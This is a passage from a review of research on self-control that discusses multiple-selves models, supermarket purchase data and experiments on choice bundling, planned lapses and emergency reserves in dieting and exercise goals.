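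People also have a reason to make concessions if the effort of self-control rises steeply with the amount of restraint. Suppose the effort is the square of the total restraint a person is using, and she faces two temptations at once, one of size 3 (to stop working) and one of size 2 (to eat a biscuit). Resisting both takes 5² = 25 units of effort, and resisting only the first takes 9. Eating the biscuit therefore saves her 16 units, whereas resisting it on a day with no work to do would take only 4. Fudenberg and Levine mention that people often reward themselves with food when they are working hard. They connect this with the theory that willpower is a limited resource, which Ainslie rejects, but the argument depends only on effort rising steeply.

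*Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences* (Chesterley, 2015) describes a model in which eating the biscuit would be a mistake. Eating something tempting puts a person into a "hot" state in which more of it becomes more appealing. The cold self therefore avoids even a single square of chocolate that it would otherwise want. Once in charge, the hot self eats more than it otherwise would, to keep the cold self from returning. In a laboratory experiment, dieters who had to eat a piece of chocolate beforehand ate more chocolate during the session. They had not decided to break their diets, so the extra eating is hard to explain as discouragement after a failure of will. Chesterley notes that the cause might be more mundane, such as already having sticky fingers.

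Both models can be right about different concessions. A small indulgence may make restraint easier in other areas, but it makes a second helping harder to refuse. The effect depends on whether the concession strengthens the craving the person is trying to control.

Nobody has observed the long-run and short-run selves directly. Fudenberg and Levine chose values for their model that could reproduce the typical person's choices in several experiments on gambling and mental distraction. These included a one-day horizon for the short-run self and an interest rate of 1 to 7 per cent a year. One set of values explained most of the results, though the fit to the distraction experiment was very sensitive to the exact numbers. In *Timing and Self‐Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) also found that if the short-run self cares only about the present period, the predictions change too much with the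 timing of decisions, even if the only change is to add periods in which nobody does anything. Giving the short-run self a little foresight removes the problem. They do not insist that there really are two selves, and say that one self with two interacting subsystems would do equally well.

### A reputation with oneself

In the 2011 paper, pocket cash can also be a mental budget, such as allowing oneself $100 for the evening. In a survey by Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy, 37 per cent of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45 per cent of those said their spending would otherwise rise a great deal. But nothing physically prevents someone from spending the rent money at the nightclub, so it isn't obvious why a mental budget would restrain anyone.

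In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole cite the survey and suggest that people keep such budgets to protect their reputation with themselves. They build on Ainslie's idea that a lapse sets a precedent, and add the assumption that a person can remember what she did last week but not how strong the craving was or how well she could have resisted it. She therefore judges her own willpower from her past behaviour, much as a stranger would.

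Suppose a dieter gets 2 units of satisfaction from an evening when she doesn't try to keep her diet, and 3 units if she tries but gives in. If she holds out, she gets 10 units of later benefit, minus 4 for the discomfort, or 6 in all. Even a failed attempt is better than none. But the pleasure of not trying is immediate, so it counts double when she decides and feels like 4. If she is sure she would fail, she compares 4 with 3 and doesn't try. She tries only if she thinks her chance of holding out is above one in three.

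Now suppose her willpower is in fact weak. At the height of the craving, the discomfort of 4 units feels like 7.5, while holding out would gain her only 7 more than giving in, so she would give in if this were the only evening. But if she remembers tomorrow that she gave in, she will conclude that she is weak and won't try again, which would leave her with 2 units tomorrow instead of at least 3. Holding out tonight therefore feels half a unit worse than giving in, but it protects at least one unit tomorrow. If she started with enough confidence to try, and tomorrow matters to her as much as today, she will hold out when the chance of remembering a lapse is more than one half.

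Ainslie's theory requires that tonight's choice influence later ones, and Bénabou and Tirole show how it could. When the dieter holds out, her belief about her willpower changes, though the willpower itself does not, and that belief determines whether she tries tomorrow. A weak motive can therefore prevail as long as she doesn't find out how weak it is.

The model also implies that being forced to behave does not teach people self-control. Someone whose parents never let her near the biscuit tin has no evidence about whether she would have restrained herself, so if her confidence was already low, she will not try to when she leaves home. Ainslie and Monterosso thought that people protect their confidence by overlooking their lapses. But in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who expects to forget tonight's lapse has less reason to avoid it, so keeping a written record should help her.

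The fear of looking weak can also make people too strict with themselves. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which people chose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. They said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something like the rent. Their wish for pleasure was the weaker motive, and they used the advance choice to reserve something for it.

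### What a weight of one-tenth is worth

A fourth approach leaves aside how the selves influence each other and assumes only that they do not waste anything. Economists developed it to study couples who share a budget. If nobody could make one self better off without making the other worse off, the person behaves as if she were choosing the split that makes this sum as large as possible:

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂

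Here u₁ and u₂ are the satisfaction of the first and second selves, and μ is the first self's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much that self counts in the joint decision. The first self decides everything when μ is 1 and has no influence when μ is 0.

Whether a self with a weight of 0.1 gets a tenth of the budget depends on how quickly each self becomes satisfied. Suppose the two selves divide £100 a month, value different things that cost the same, and get satisfaction from money in the same way. The table shows what the weaker self receives each month, including one case in which the selves draw lots for the money instead of sharing it.

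| How the money is divided | Weaker self's usual month | Weaker self's average |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, each pound as satisfying as the last (u = x) | £0 | £0 |
| Weighted sum, square-root satisfaction (u = √x) | £1.22 | £1.22 |
| Weighted sum, logarithmic satisfaction (u = ln x) | £10 | £10 |
| Weighted sum, satisfaction that levels off faster (u = −1/x) | £25 | £25 |
| A draw for all of it, with a one in ten chance | £0, but £100 one month in ten | £10 |

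In the first row, a pound spent on the weaker self adds 0.1 to the total and a pound spent on the stronger self adds 0.9, so the stronger self gets every pound. The weaker self would get nothing even with a weight of 0.49. With a weight of 0.1, it would get money only if its goods cost less than a ninth as much as the stronger self's goods, and then it would get every pound.

If satisfaction is logarithmic, each further pound matters less the more a self already has. The weaker self's first few pounds therefore add more to the total than the stronger self's last few. The total is highest when the weaker self gets £10 and the stronger self gets £90, because one more pound would then add the same amount for either self (0.1/10 = 0.9/90). So a weak motive does best under joint maximisation when the stronger motive is easy to satisfy. If the stronger motive can always make equally good use of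 one more pound, a motive with a small weight may get nothing.

The draw is a simple form of intermittent control. Fudenberg and Levine mention two models in which the long-run self is only sometimes in charge. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, it is sometimes unable to take control, and in Benhabib and Bisin's, it sometimes chooses not to. The draw and the logarithmic split both give the weaker self £10 a month on average, but which is more useful depends on what it wants. If it wants a £60 concert ticket and can't save up, £10 a month will never buy one, while a one in ten chance each month of getting the whole budget will buy about one a year. If it wants something every month, such as food for a pet, the draw is much worse because it leaves the weaker self with nothing in about nine months out of ten.

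These three outcomes can be hard to distinguish in ordinary records. Suppose a person draws lots before each of 30 dinners in a month, and the weaker self has a one in ten chance each time. It would win about three dinners a month, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Someone who saw only the monthly totals would see its share vary around 10 per cent by 5 or 6 points. A bargain whose terms keep changing a little would look the same.

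### Testing the model on groceries

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2020) tested the weighted-sum model on the records of 3,645 people in Britain who scanned all the groceries they brought home at some time between 2005 and 2011. They all lived alone, which ruled out bargaining with a spouse or flatmate. The working paper *A new year, a new you?* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2019) describes the method most fully. The researchers sorted 113,025 products into 85 groups and added up each person's purchases by month, for between 24 and 84 months.

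They then assumed that each shopper has a healthy self that values only healthy food and an unhealthy self that values only the rest. They ranked the 85 food groups by a British government score that rises with sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories and falls with fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables. The researchers assigned vegetables and pulses to the healthy self, and chocolate and biscuits to the unhealthy one. They let the dividing line vary from person to person across 27 groups in the middle. Each self has fixed tastes, but the bargaining weight can change every month.

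The test looks for choices that no fixed tastes could explain. Suppose that in March apples cost £2 a bag and carrots £1, and a shopper buys two bags of apples. In April the prices are swapped, and she buys two bags of carrots. Each time she chose the one that cost twice as much, so she seems to prefer apples to carrots and also carrots to apples. A healthy self with stable tastes would not do this. But if she buys fewer apples and carrots in April because she spent the money on chocolate, the model treats this as a change in the bargaining weight.

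Almost 20 per cent of people passed this test exactly, nearly twice as many as passed the corresponding test for a single self with stable tastes over all 85 groups. Most of the others came close, and on average a change of about 1 per cent in the budget would have made their purchases fit. The two-selves model fitted better than the single-self model for about two-thirds of people.

Everybody nearly passed the test, which might mean it was too easy. To check, Cherchye and colleagues ran the same test on random baskets that each person could have afforded. For most people, hardly any of the random baskets fitted as well as the real ones, so the two-selves model could have failed. Its comparison with the single-self model is less secure. The researchers chose each person's dividing line between healthy and unhealthy food to make the two-selves model fit best, and the single-self model had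 no such adjustment. More importantly, the single-self model fails if a person's tastes change with the season. The result suggests that people's appetite for healthy food as a whole rises and falls relative to their appetite for unhealthy food. A struggle between two selves would cause that, but a hot summer or a new job might too.

### How far the balance moves

The balance does move over the year, with people on average buying their healthiest food in January and steadily less healthy food until December. For the median person, the share of calories from healthy food fell by about 5 percentage points from the first quarter to the last. That is as large as the difference in this share between people of normal weight (51 per cent) and obese people (46 per cent). The Copenhagen Post's *New year, new you?* (2022) describes a similar decline among some 2,500 Danish households, a pattern that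 hardly changed even in the first year of the pandemic.

In some people, the healthy self may make a resolution in January and gradually lose its hold. But in a column about the British research, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2018) report that January was the healthiest month for only about a third of the people studied. The healthiest months of the others were spread fairly evenly over the rest of the year, and some people's diets improved between the first quarter and the last.

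The researchers next asked how much of each person's variation had ordinary causes. According to the published abstract, prices, food budgets, advertising and the weather explain around a fifth of it. The 2019 working paper puts the share at a quarter, although it reports a mean of 23 per cent and a median of 21 per cent. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2017) had attributed about 20 per cent to prices and budgets alone, but that estimate had dropped to 12 per cent by 2019.

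Even a fifth may be an overestimate, because the working paper fits at least six explanatory variables to each person's record separately, and some records are only 24 months long. By chance, six variables would account for about 26 per cent of the variation in 24 months of random noise, and about 7 per cent in 84 months. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the ordinary causes they measured may explain very little.

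That leaves at least three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and Cherchye and colleagues suggest that this remainder partly reflects a lack of self-control. Holidays and birthdays account for only a little of it. They point out that the unexplained variation was larger among people who called themselves impulsive, but the difference is small. After removing the ordinary causes, the standard deviation of the share of spending on healthy food was 7.7 points for the more impulsive half and 7.4 for the less impulsive half.

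Rich and poor differ more, with swings of 9.1 points for the fifth with the lowest incomes and 6.5 for the fifth with the highest. But the researchers estimated income from spending on groceries and household goods. One extra cake changes the proportions of a small basket more than those of a large one, so people who buy less, and are therefore classed as poor, might show bigger swings even if their self-control were identical.

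Chance may matter for everyone else too. The standard deviation of a person's healthy share of calories was 20.5 percentage points from week to week and 10.0 from month to month. Averaging four unrelated weeks would also halve it, so much of the monthly movement could be what remains of short-lived ups and downs, such as a big bag of rice one week and a birthday cake the next, with only a modest slow drift. Cherchye and colleagues used monthly totals to smooth out the swings of people who eat cake one day and make up for it the next, but a self that takes control now and then would show up in those swings.

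### Why the records do not reveal a bargain

Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that their results are equally compatible with selves that do not cooperate, so these purchases do not show that two selves made a deal. In the model, each self benefits only from its own food, so there is no shared good that either could neglect. If the healthy self shopped on Mondays and the unhealthy self on Fridays, each spending whatever it liked, the month's receipts could be the same as if they had agreed on how to divide the budget. In the 2018 column, the researchers say they take no position on how the selves interact, and that many models of multiple selves predict the same behaviour.

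We can't infer the bargaining weight from the share of spending either. For a given person, prices and budget, a higher share for healthy food means a higher weight. But as the £100 example shows, a 10 per cent share could come from a weight of 0.1 if satisfaction is logarithmic, or from a weight of 0.25 if it follows a square root.

Defining the selves by the food they buy can also misclassify purchases. When a dieter buys a tub of ice cream for the Saturday scoop that her own rule allows, the model attributes the purchase to her unhealthy self, although her long-range interest agreed to it and may even benefit from it. Crisps she buys for guests are also attributed to the unhealthy self. Ainslie distinguishes interests by what they aim to get and when, so the same item can serve either a short-range or a long-range interest.

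The study's most serious limitation for the question of how weak motives fare is that neither self was weak. The median person spent 52 per cent of the food budget on healthy food, and half of the people spent between 41 and 62 per cent. Healthy food supplied about 48 per cent of calories. Because the two selves were nearly equal, the results would not show whether a self with a weight of 0.1 gets a tenth of everything, gets nothing, or occasionally decides alone.

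The same kind of records could help answer that question. To study a weak motive, a researcher could pick out foods that take up only 1 or 2 per cent of someone's spending over several years and look at the individual shopping trips. A person who buys a little of such a food almost every week is treating the motive behind it differently from one who buys none for months and then buys a lot at once. The researcher would still have to separate the effect of motives from the effects of stocking up and special offers.

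## Experiments on choosing one at a time or in series

Grocery records show what people bought, but not whether they thought of one purchase as part of a series. Researchers can control this in the laboratory by offering the same smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards either one pair at a time or in series. They then check whether people who choose the smaller-sooner reward in single choices switch to the larger-later one when the choices are joined. Ainslie's theory predicts that they often will, because hyperbolic discounting makes the later reward look relatively better in pairs that are still far off.

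Researchers have linked choices together in two ways. Some impose the bundle, so that one choice fixes the rewards on every occasion. Others let people choose afresh each time and only make them aware that the choices form a series. Imposed bundling tests whether people add up discounted rewards as Ainslie's theory says, but it can't test recursive self-prediction, because it leaves no later choices to predict. A dieter with a personal rule is choosing afresh each time, since whatever she does tonight, she will be free to eat ice cream next week.

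### When one choice fixes the whole series

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered sugar solution at once, and the other delivered 150 microlitres of it after three seconds. In some sessions, each press produced one reward. In others, each press produced the chosen delay and reward three times in a row, at six-second intervals. Over 72 daily sessions, the researchers varied the size of the immediate reward from 25 to 150 microlitres.

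The rats chose the delayed reward more often when rewards came in threes, in both halves of the experiment. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, where neither lever was the obvious choice. The hyperbolic formula predicts this kind of shift. For a rat with a k of 0.5 per second, the delayed reward is worth 60 immediate microlitres in a single choice and 75 in a series of three. The rats collected about the same number of rewards from their choices before they stopped, 54 on average in the single sessions and 56 in the bundled ones, so the shift probably didn't happen because rats receiving triple rewards filled up sooner and cared less about getting sugar at once. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so bundling can have this effect without them.

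Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, ran a much larger online experiment with 252 adults. Participants chose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and the delay changed with their answers until it reached roughly the longest wait they would accept. They then made similar choices with the same totals split into three or nine instalments. With three instalments and a delay of three weeks, for example, they could have about $167 now, again in three weeks and again in six weeks, or about $333 in each of weeks three, six and nine. Keeping the totals constant mattered because people tend to be more patient about larger sums, which could have explained earlier results.

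The table shows the average wait participants would accept before the first payment, excluding 30 people who failed attention checks. The predictions are for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

| Number of payments | Observed wait | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days | 266 days |

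The hyperbolic formula predicts the averages well, whereas the exponential one wrongly predicts that bundling makes no difference. The hyperbolic formula was much less accurate for individuals. With three payments, a person's wait typically differed from the prediction by a factor of about seven, though some of this error must come from measuring each wait with only five questions.

The averages also have a simpler explanation. The gap between payments equaled the delay, so at 715 days the nine smaller payments would take almost 16 years and the nine larger ones almost 18. A person who picked the larger total because both options would take many years would look like a hyperbolic discounter without adding up any discounted values.

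Stein and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with rats, in which only bundles of nine had a clear effect. The 2022 paper *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* extended the method to 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. About half chose between imaginary gains and the others between imaginary losses, such as losing $450 now or $900 later. The researchers first estimated the delay at which $900 lost half its value to each smoker, and used that estimate to space the payments.

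Bundles of three and of nine both made delayed gains and losses count for more than they did in single choices, with no clear difference between the two sizes. The effect was larger for losses, which adding up discounted values can't explain because the formula treats gains and losses alike. One suggestion in the paper is that people dread a coming loss and want to get it over with. If the same holds for health, a smoker might do better to think about years of worsening breathlessness than about years of good health. But the experiment dealt only with money and did not test whether anyone smoked less.

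In all these experiments, the motive for the later reward did better when somebody else had bundled the choices together. But imposed bundling is much like precommitment. A person who chooses for nine occasions at once is choosing for eight of them in advance, when the temptation is weaker, and can't change her mind when they arrive.

### When people only hear that the choices are linked

Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested both ways of joining choices in one experiment with money (60 people) and another with food (34 people). *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes the three groups. People in the "free" group chose between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward on several occasions spread over weeks. The "suggested" group did the same, but before their first choice the experimenters told them that it would usually predict their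 later ones. In the "forced" group, the first choice determined all the others.

People were more patient after the suggestion than without it, and more patient still when the first choice was binding. Only the suggested condition bears on self-prediction, and Stein and Madden note that its effect was statistically significant for food but not for money. With 60 people split across three conditions, the money experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

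Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), used the same three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The students made four choices about money, two weeks apart, and received what they chose. Smokers chose the larger-later reward more often when the researchers suggested that they view the series as a whole, or forced them to, and this preference grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither pattern.

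The researchers had expected the non-smokers to benefit less, because they thought people without a tendency to addiction already see such choices as a series. But if the groups were equal in size, only ten smokers and ten non-smokers heard the suggestion, which is too few to say with much confidence that the two groups respond differently. Ainslie himself regards the effects in these two studies as modest, and points out that the series were short and the rewards small.

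The suggestion itself is also a problem. In *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, a doctoral thesis in economics, Schuhr objects that Kirby and Guastello told people as fact that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, though nobody had established this. Schuhr argues that experimenters in economics should not mislead participants, even unintentionally. The wording could also distort the result, since people may take it as a hint about which choice the experimenter wants. Schuhr also ran an experiment, paying people real money over many months, and found choices consistent with bundling.

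### When a later choice becomes an excuse

Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that seeing a choice as one of a series can make people more self-indulgent. In their first experiment, 80 students chose a free film to watch that weekend. Some films were highbrow, and others were lowbrow, fun but forgettable. Half the students knew only about this choice, while the other half expected to choose again the following week. Those who expected another choice were more likely to pick a lowbrow film.

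The same thing happened with magazines, snacks and money. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the tempting option in each comparison.

| Tempting option and its alternative | People compared | Expecting no later choice | Expecting the same choice again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow or highbrow film | 80 | 58% | 80% |
| Lowbrow or highbrow magazine | 60 | 53% | 83% |
| Large cookie or fat-free yogurt | 60 | 57% | 83% |
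| Cookie or yogurt, second experiment | 80 | 48% | 70% |
| 100 rupees now or 175 in two weeks | 132 | 37% | 65% |
| Cookie or yogurt, third experiment | 60 | 47% | 90% |

Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to behave better next time. When one group of women was asked which magazine they would want the following week, 67 per cent named a highbrow one. In a similar group that actually chose a week later, only 36 per cent did. In one of the snack experiments, women who expected to choose again rated the guilt they would feel about eating the cookie at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 among those who expected no later choice.

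People did not make up for their indulgence afterwards. In the magazine experiment, both groups chose again a week later, and 53 per cent of those who had expected a second choice took a lowbrow magazine, compared with 40 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but if people had simply wanted one of each, one would expect the first group to have swung towards highbrow magazines. Over both weeks, that group picked lowbrow magazines 68 per cent of the time, and the other group 47 per cent.

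This is the "obvious hitch" that Ainslie saw in bundling. Khan and Dhar's participants behaved as if they had planned to indulge once and wait every time after that, and many then failed to wait. Knowing that a choice is one of a series does not help the long-range motive if a person thinks she can treat today as an exception.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. If the true effects were as large as the measured ones, six comparisons of this size would all reach statistical significance only about one time in nine. Still, in the six comparisons combined, 76 per cent of those who expected another choice took the tempting option, compared with 48 per cent of those who didn't. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

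Khan and Dhar also tried fixing the following week's snack in advance. Among women told that they would receive a yogurt that week, 90 per cent took the cookie now, compared with 70 per cent of those who would be free to choose again and 43 per cent of those told that they would receive a cookie.

These conditions resemble Monterosso's problem, in which a smoker loses her reason to refuse a cigarette once an angel has settled her future smoking either way. Nearly all the women who were sure of a yogurt indulged, which fits this argument, but those who were sure of a cookie indulged less than the women whose later snack was undecided, which does not. They may not have wanted two cookies, and a cookie next week is hardly comparable to a packet of cigarettes a day for life.

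### What decides which effect appears

The results most likely conflict because people held different beliefs about how today's choice was linked to later ones. Khan and Dhar tested this in the last comparison in the table, by adding a group that received a suggestion like Kirby and Guastello's. The experimenters told this group that whichever snack they chose today, they would probably choose it again next week, because they would be in the same situation. In this group, 53 per cent took the cookie, compared with 90 per cent of those who expected to choose again but heard no such suggestion.

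This makes the two sets of experiments easier to reconcile. Kirby and Guastello's free group made a series of choices over several weeks and probably knew that more were coming. If so, they most resemble the people in Khan and Dhar's experiment who expected another choice, not those who thought they were choosing only once. In both sets of experiments, then, people who expected further choices became more patient when told that their first choice predicted the rest.

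The comparison with a single choice is less encouraging for Ainslie. Of the people who expected no later choice, 47 per cent took the cookie, about the same share as among those given the suggestion. The suggestion therefore removed the excuse that next week's choice had provided, but it did not make people favour the yogurt more than they would in a single choice. Ainslie could reply that two occasions are too few, since in the weekly example the later rewards did not overtake the early ones until the third week. A fairer test would compare a single choice with a long series that people believe to be linked.

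The effect also seems to depend on how much self-control people have. In the experiment with rupees, Khan and Dhar divided participants by their answers to a questionnaire about impulsiveness. Among those with high self-control, 21 per cent took the immediate money when they expected no later choice, but 64 per cent did so when they expected another. Most of those with low self-control took the immediate money even without a later choice as an excuse. The figures for them were 70 per cent when they expected no later choice and 65 per cent when they expected another, a difference that could easily be chance.

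This seems inconsistent with Hofmeyr and colleagues' explanation of why the suggestion did not help non-smokers. If people with good self-control already treated each choice as a precedent for the next, hearing about a later choice should not have tripled the share who took the immediate money. They may resist single temptations for another reason, such as guilt, which expecting to do better next time can weaken.

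A later choice also has to be relevant to serve as an excuse. Planning to watch a serious film next week does not excuse a cookie today, though planning to have yogurt may. When Khan and Dhar told women choosing a snack that they would choose a film the following week, 63 per cent took the cookie, not significantly more than the 57 per cent who took it when they expected no later choice.

A dieter who reminds herself that there will be many more evenings like this one may therefore become either more or less likely to eat ice cream tonight. If she expects to do on those evenings whatever she does tonight, she has a reason to leave the ice cream in the freezer. If she expects to be stricter from tomorrow, thinking about those evenings makes it easier to eat the ice cream now.

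### An attempt to observe self-prediction

It is not yet clear whether people link their choices in this way when no experimenter tells them to. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, asked people what they expected to learn from their own behaviour. They analysed the results of 168 people in a three-week experiment, which Ainslie has disputed. On two days about a week apart, each person could complete up to 40 screens of tedious work, such as dragging 40 sliders to set positions. The first five screens earned €5 and the last five 10 cents, and people could stop whenever they liked.

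Some days before the first work session, participants said how many screens they wanted to commit to. They also estimated the chances that they would do at least 20 screens in both sessions, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann could use these four estimates to calculate how much each person thought the first session would reveal about the second.

The participants did have a self-control problem. Beforehand, 70 per cent wanted to commit to at least 20 screens in the first session, but only 54 per cent did that many. Of those who reached 20 screens in the first session, 73 per cent also reached 20 in the second, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Some people are more diligent than others or mind the task less, so this gap doesn't show that working hard once leads people to work hard again. But participants still had good reason to consider their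 first session when predicting how they would do in the second.

People greatly underestimated how much they would learn from the first session. Those who did fewer than 20 screens in that session had predicted beforehand, on average, a 37 per cent chance of reaching 20 in the second. Their estimates implied that a poor first session would lower this to 30 per cent. After the poor session, they put it at 18 per cent, and only 7 per cent of them reached 20 screens in the second session. Across all participants, the first session improved the accuracy of predictions eight times as much as the initial estimates implied.

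Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that people will find it hard to control themselves by bundling, because bundling requires them to believe that their present behaviour predicts their later behaviour. The results fit Khan and Dhar's finding that people expect to choose better next week than they actually do.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's participants who had done badly lowered their expectations by nearly as much as the evidence warranted. That supports Ainslie's claim that a lapse damages a person's confidence in her later choices. But the prospect of this damage can keep a dieter from eating ice cream tonight only if she foresees it, and the participants largely did not anticipate what they would learn from their failures.

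Ainslie replied that these people had probably made no resolutions, which fits the design of the experiment. They had said how much they wanted to work, but there was only a 5 per cent chance that the experimenters would hold them to it, and falling short broke no personal rule. Someone who had vowed to do 20 screens in both sessions would have had more reason to think about what failing in the first would mean for the second.

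The reply suggests an experiment that could count against Ainslie. Researchers could repeat the study and ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to adopt a rule covering both sessions. If Ainslie is right, this group should expect to learn more about the second session from the first, and those who expect this most strongly should be the most likely to keep the rule. If the group kept the rule without expecting to learn more than the other participants, something other than self-prediction would have to explain their resolve.

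## Experiments on small concessions and weak moral motives

Another way to deal with a persistent craving is to make a small concession to it, like the dieter's Saturday scoop. This should make the craving easier to resist on other evenings. Researchers have tested for this effect by offering people mixed portions of food, days off from a diet, and permission to miss some days of exercise. They have mostly measured what people did afterwards, not how strong the craving was.

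### A few fries with the salad

In *Vice-Virtue Bundles*, Liu, Haws and colleagues (2015) offered people snacks that combined healthy and unhealthy food without making the portion bigger. In the first experiment, 62 graduate students camping out for basketball tickets chose between carrots and crisps. In the second, 95 people at a university chose between apple slices and chocolate cookies. About half of each group had to choose one food, and the rest could also choose a mixture.

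| Unhealthy share of the plate | Crisps: no mixtures offered | Crisps: mixtures offered | Cookies: no mixtures offered | Cookies: mixtures offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 24% | 63% | 22% |
| A quarter | – | 38% | – | 22% |
| Half | – | 31% | – | 41% |
| Three-quarters | – | 3% | – | 4% |
| All | 36% | 3% | 37% | 10% |

The mixtures raised the share of people who took something unhealthy from 37 to 77 per cent, but most of these people took less of it, and average calories hardly changed. Fewer people therefore acted mainly on the motive for indulgence, while many more acted on it a little.

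In a third experiment, a hundred people imagined choosing a side dish in a cafeteria, first between salad and fries and then with mixtures included. Of the 43 who had chosen fries, about half switched to a plate that was half salad, and the group's average fell by 109 calories. Of the 57 who had chosen salad, about half added a quarter-portion of fries. The average rose by 70 calories among those who found fries tastier than salad, and by 45 among the others. A small concession helps the long-range motive in someone who would otherwise have given in completely, but hurts it in someone who would have held out.

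Liu and colleagues explain these choices with a weighted sum much like the one in the bargaining model. In their invented example, a plate of only salad scores 0 for taste and 40 for health, and a plate of only fries scores 40 for taste and 0 for health. Each quarter of the plate switched from salad to fries lowers the health score by 10 points, but the first quarter adds 23 points for taste and the last adds only 2. If taste has a weight of 0.55 and health 0.45, the half-and-half plate has the highest total, at 27.15, compared with 22 for all fries and 18 for all salad.

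With the same numbers, the health motive needs a weight of only just over one-sixth to put a quarter-portion of salad on the plate, because the last fries add so little taste. If every quarter of fries added 10 points of taste, it would need a weight of more than one-half. This is another case in which a weak motive does well because the stronger one is easy to satisfy.

People might also choose mixtures just because they like variety. To check, Liu and colleagues removed the half-and-half plate in a fourth experiment. Of 39 people who had chosen fries over salad, 49 per cent then took the plate with only a quarter fries, and 21 per cent took the one with three-quarters fries. When the other food was macaroni cheese, which is no healthier, only 19 per cent of the fries-choosers took the quarter-fries plate, a difference that a liking for variety would not produce.

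Only the cookie experiment followed people after the snack. The next day, 81 of them listed everything they had eaten. Those who had been free to choose a mixture reported 886 calories for the rest of the day, compared with 1,112 for the others. Including the snack, the totals were 992 and 1,204, a difference that could be due to chance. There is no sign here of the effect that Chesterley's model of "hot" states would predict, in which eating a cookie leads people to eat more cookies. But the comparison includes people who took only apple, so it does not isolate the effect of the concession.

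### A day off from the diet

A concession can also last a whole day. *The benefits of behaving badly on occasion* (Coelho do Vale, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2016) compared a steady diet with one that included planned lapses. The steady diet allowed 1,500 calories every day, while the other allowed 1,300 on six days and 2,700 on the seventh (Jarrett, 2016, *Good news! Planning naughty lapses can help you achieve your goals*). Both diets total 10,500 calories a week, because the dieter makes up for the free day in advance by eating 200 fewer calories on each of the other six.

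In the first experiment, 59 students chose a week of imaginary meals. Those with a free day expected to have more self-control left at the end, and thought of more ways to resist a snack aisle. In the second, 36 people dieted for two weeks. Those with a free day enjoyed the diet more, stayed more motivated and lost as much weight as the others. In a third study, 64 people who were already pursuing a goal, such as saving money, considered plans with and without scheduled breaks and found the plans with breaks more motivating.

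Both diets allowed the same number of calories, so we would expect equal weight loss if people kept to them. The result is useful because it suggests that the free day did not lead people to break the diet during the rest of the week. But each dieter had only about two free days, and the experiment included only 36 people, whose weight fluctuates from day to day, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

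The concession was also smaller than it sounds. *Consumption breakdowns* (Coelho do Vale, 2007), an earlier account of the research, says that 1,500 calories is 40 per cent below what an average adult needs, which implies a requirement of 2,500. The free day allowed about 200 calories more than that. PsyBlog quotes the researchers' warning that lapses should be "minor and temporary" or they will become the norm, but nobody in the experiments dieted long enough to test this.

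The 2007 work also tested whether it matters if people expect a break. Seventy-five students did two rounds of a tiring mental task with a two-minute rest in between. Half knew about the rest beforehand, and the others learned of it only when it came. Those who had not known reported a slightly larger drop in self-control by the end. This suggests that some of a concession's benefit comes from looking forward to it. If so, looking forward to her Saturday scoop may already help the dieter on Thursday, but the evidence is a small difference on a questionnaire.

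### Permitted misses

A person can allow herself a few lapses and try not to use them, instead of scheduling one. Sharif (2017) calls this an emergency reserve in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence*, a dissertation that includes research published with Suzanne Shu the same year. In one experiment, 226 people could earn a dollar a day for a week by typing out 35 CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to check that a visitor is human. They earned five dollars more if they met a weekly goal.

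Some people had a goal of five days to earn the bonus. Others had a goal of seven days with up to two excused, so they also needed only five. In the group with excused days, 53 per cent earned the bonus, compared with 26 per cent in the group with the five-day goal. Among people who had to complete all seven days, 21 per cent earned it, and only 32 per cent completed at least five.

Sharif's explanation is that people dislike using up something meant for emergencies. In another experiment, 601 people looked for differences between two pictures and could give up whenever they liked. Those with a spare "emergency" point found 7.0 differences on average, compared with 5.9 for people whose goal was one point lower. When the spare point was labeled "bonus" instead, people found 6.3. The gap between the two labels could be chance, but it is in the direction Sharif predicted. If she is right, people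 who are allowed some time off when they want to stop take less of it than they would have without the allowance.

Sharif and Shu (2021) tested emergency reserves on walking goals in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*. They measured how much 273 students and staff normally walked in a week, set each person a daily goal 20 per cent higher, and randomly assigned each person one of four weekly goals for the next four weeks.

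| Weekly goal | Days per week on which people met the step goal | Chance of meeting it on the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days, with two skips a week | 4.0 | 55% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over the four weeks | 3.8 | 48% |
| Five days | 3.1 | 44% |
| Seven days | 2.8 | 37% |

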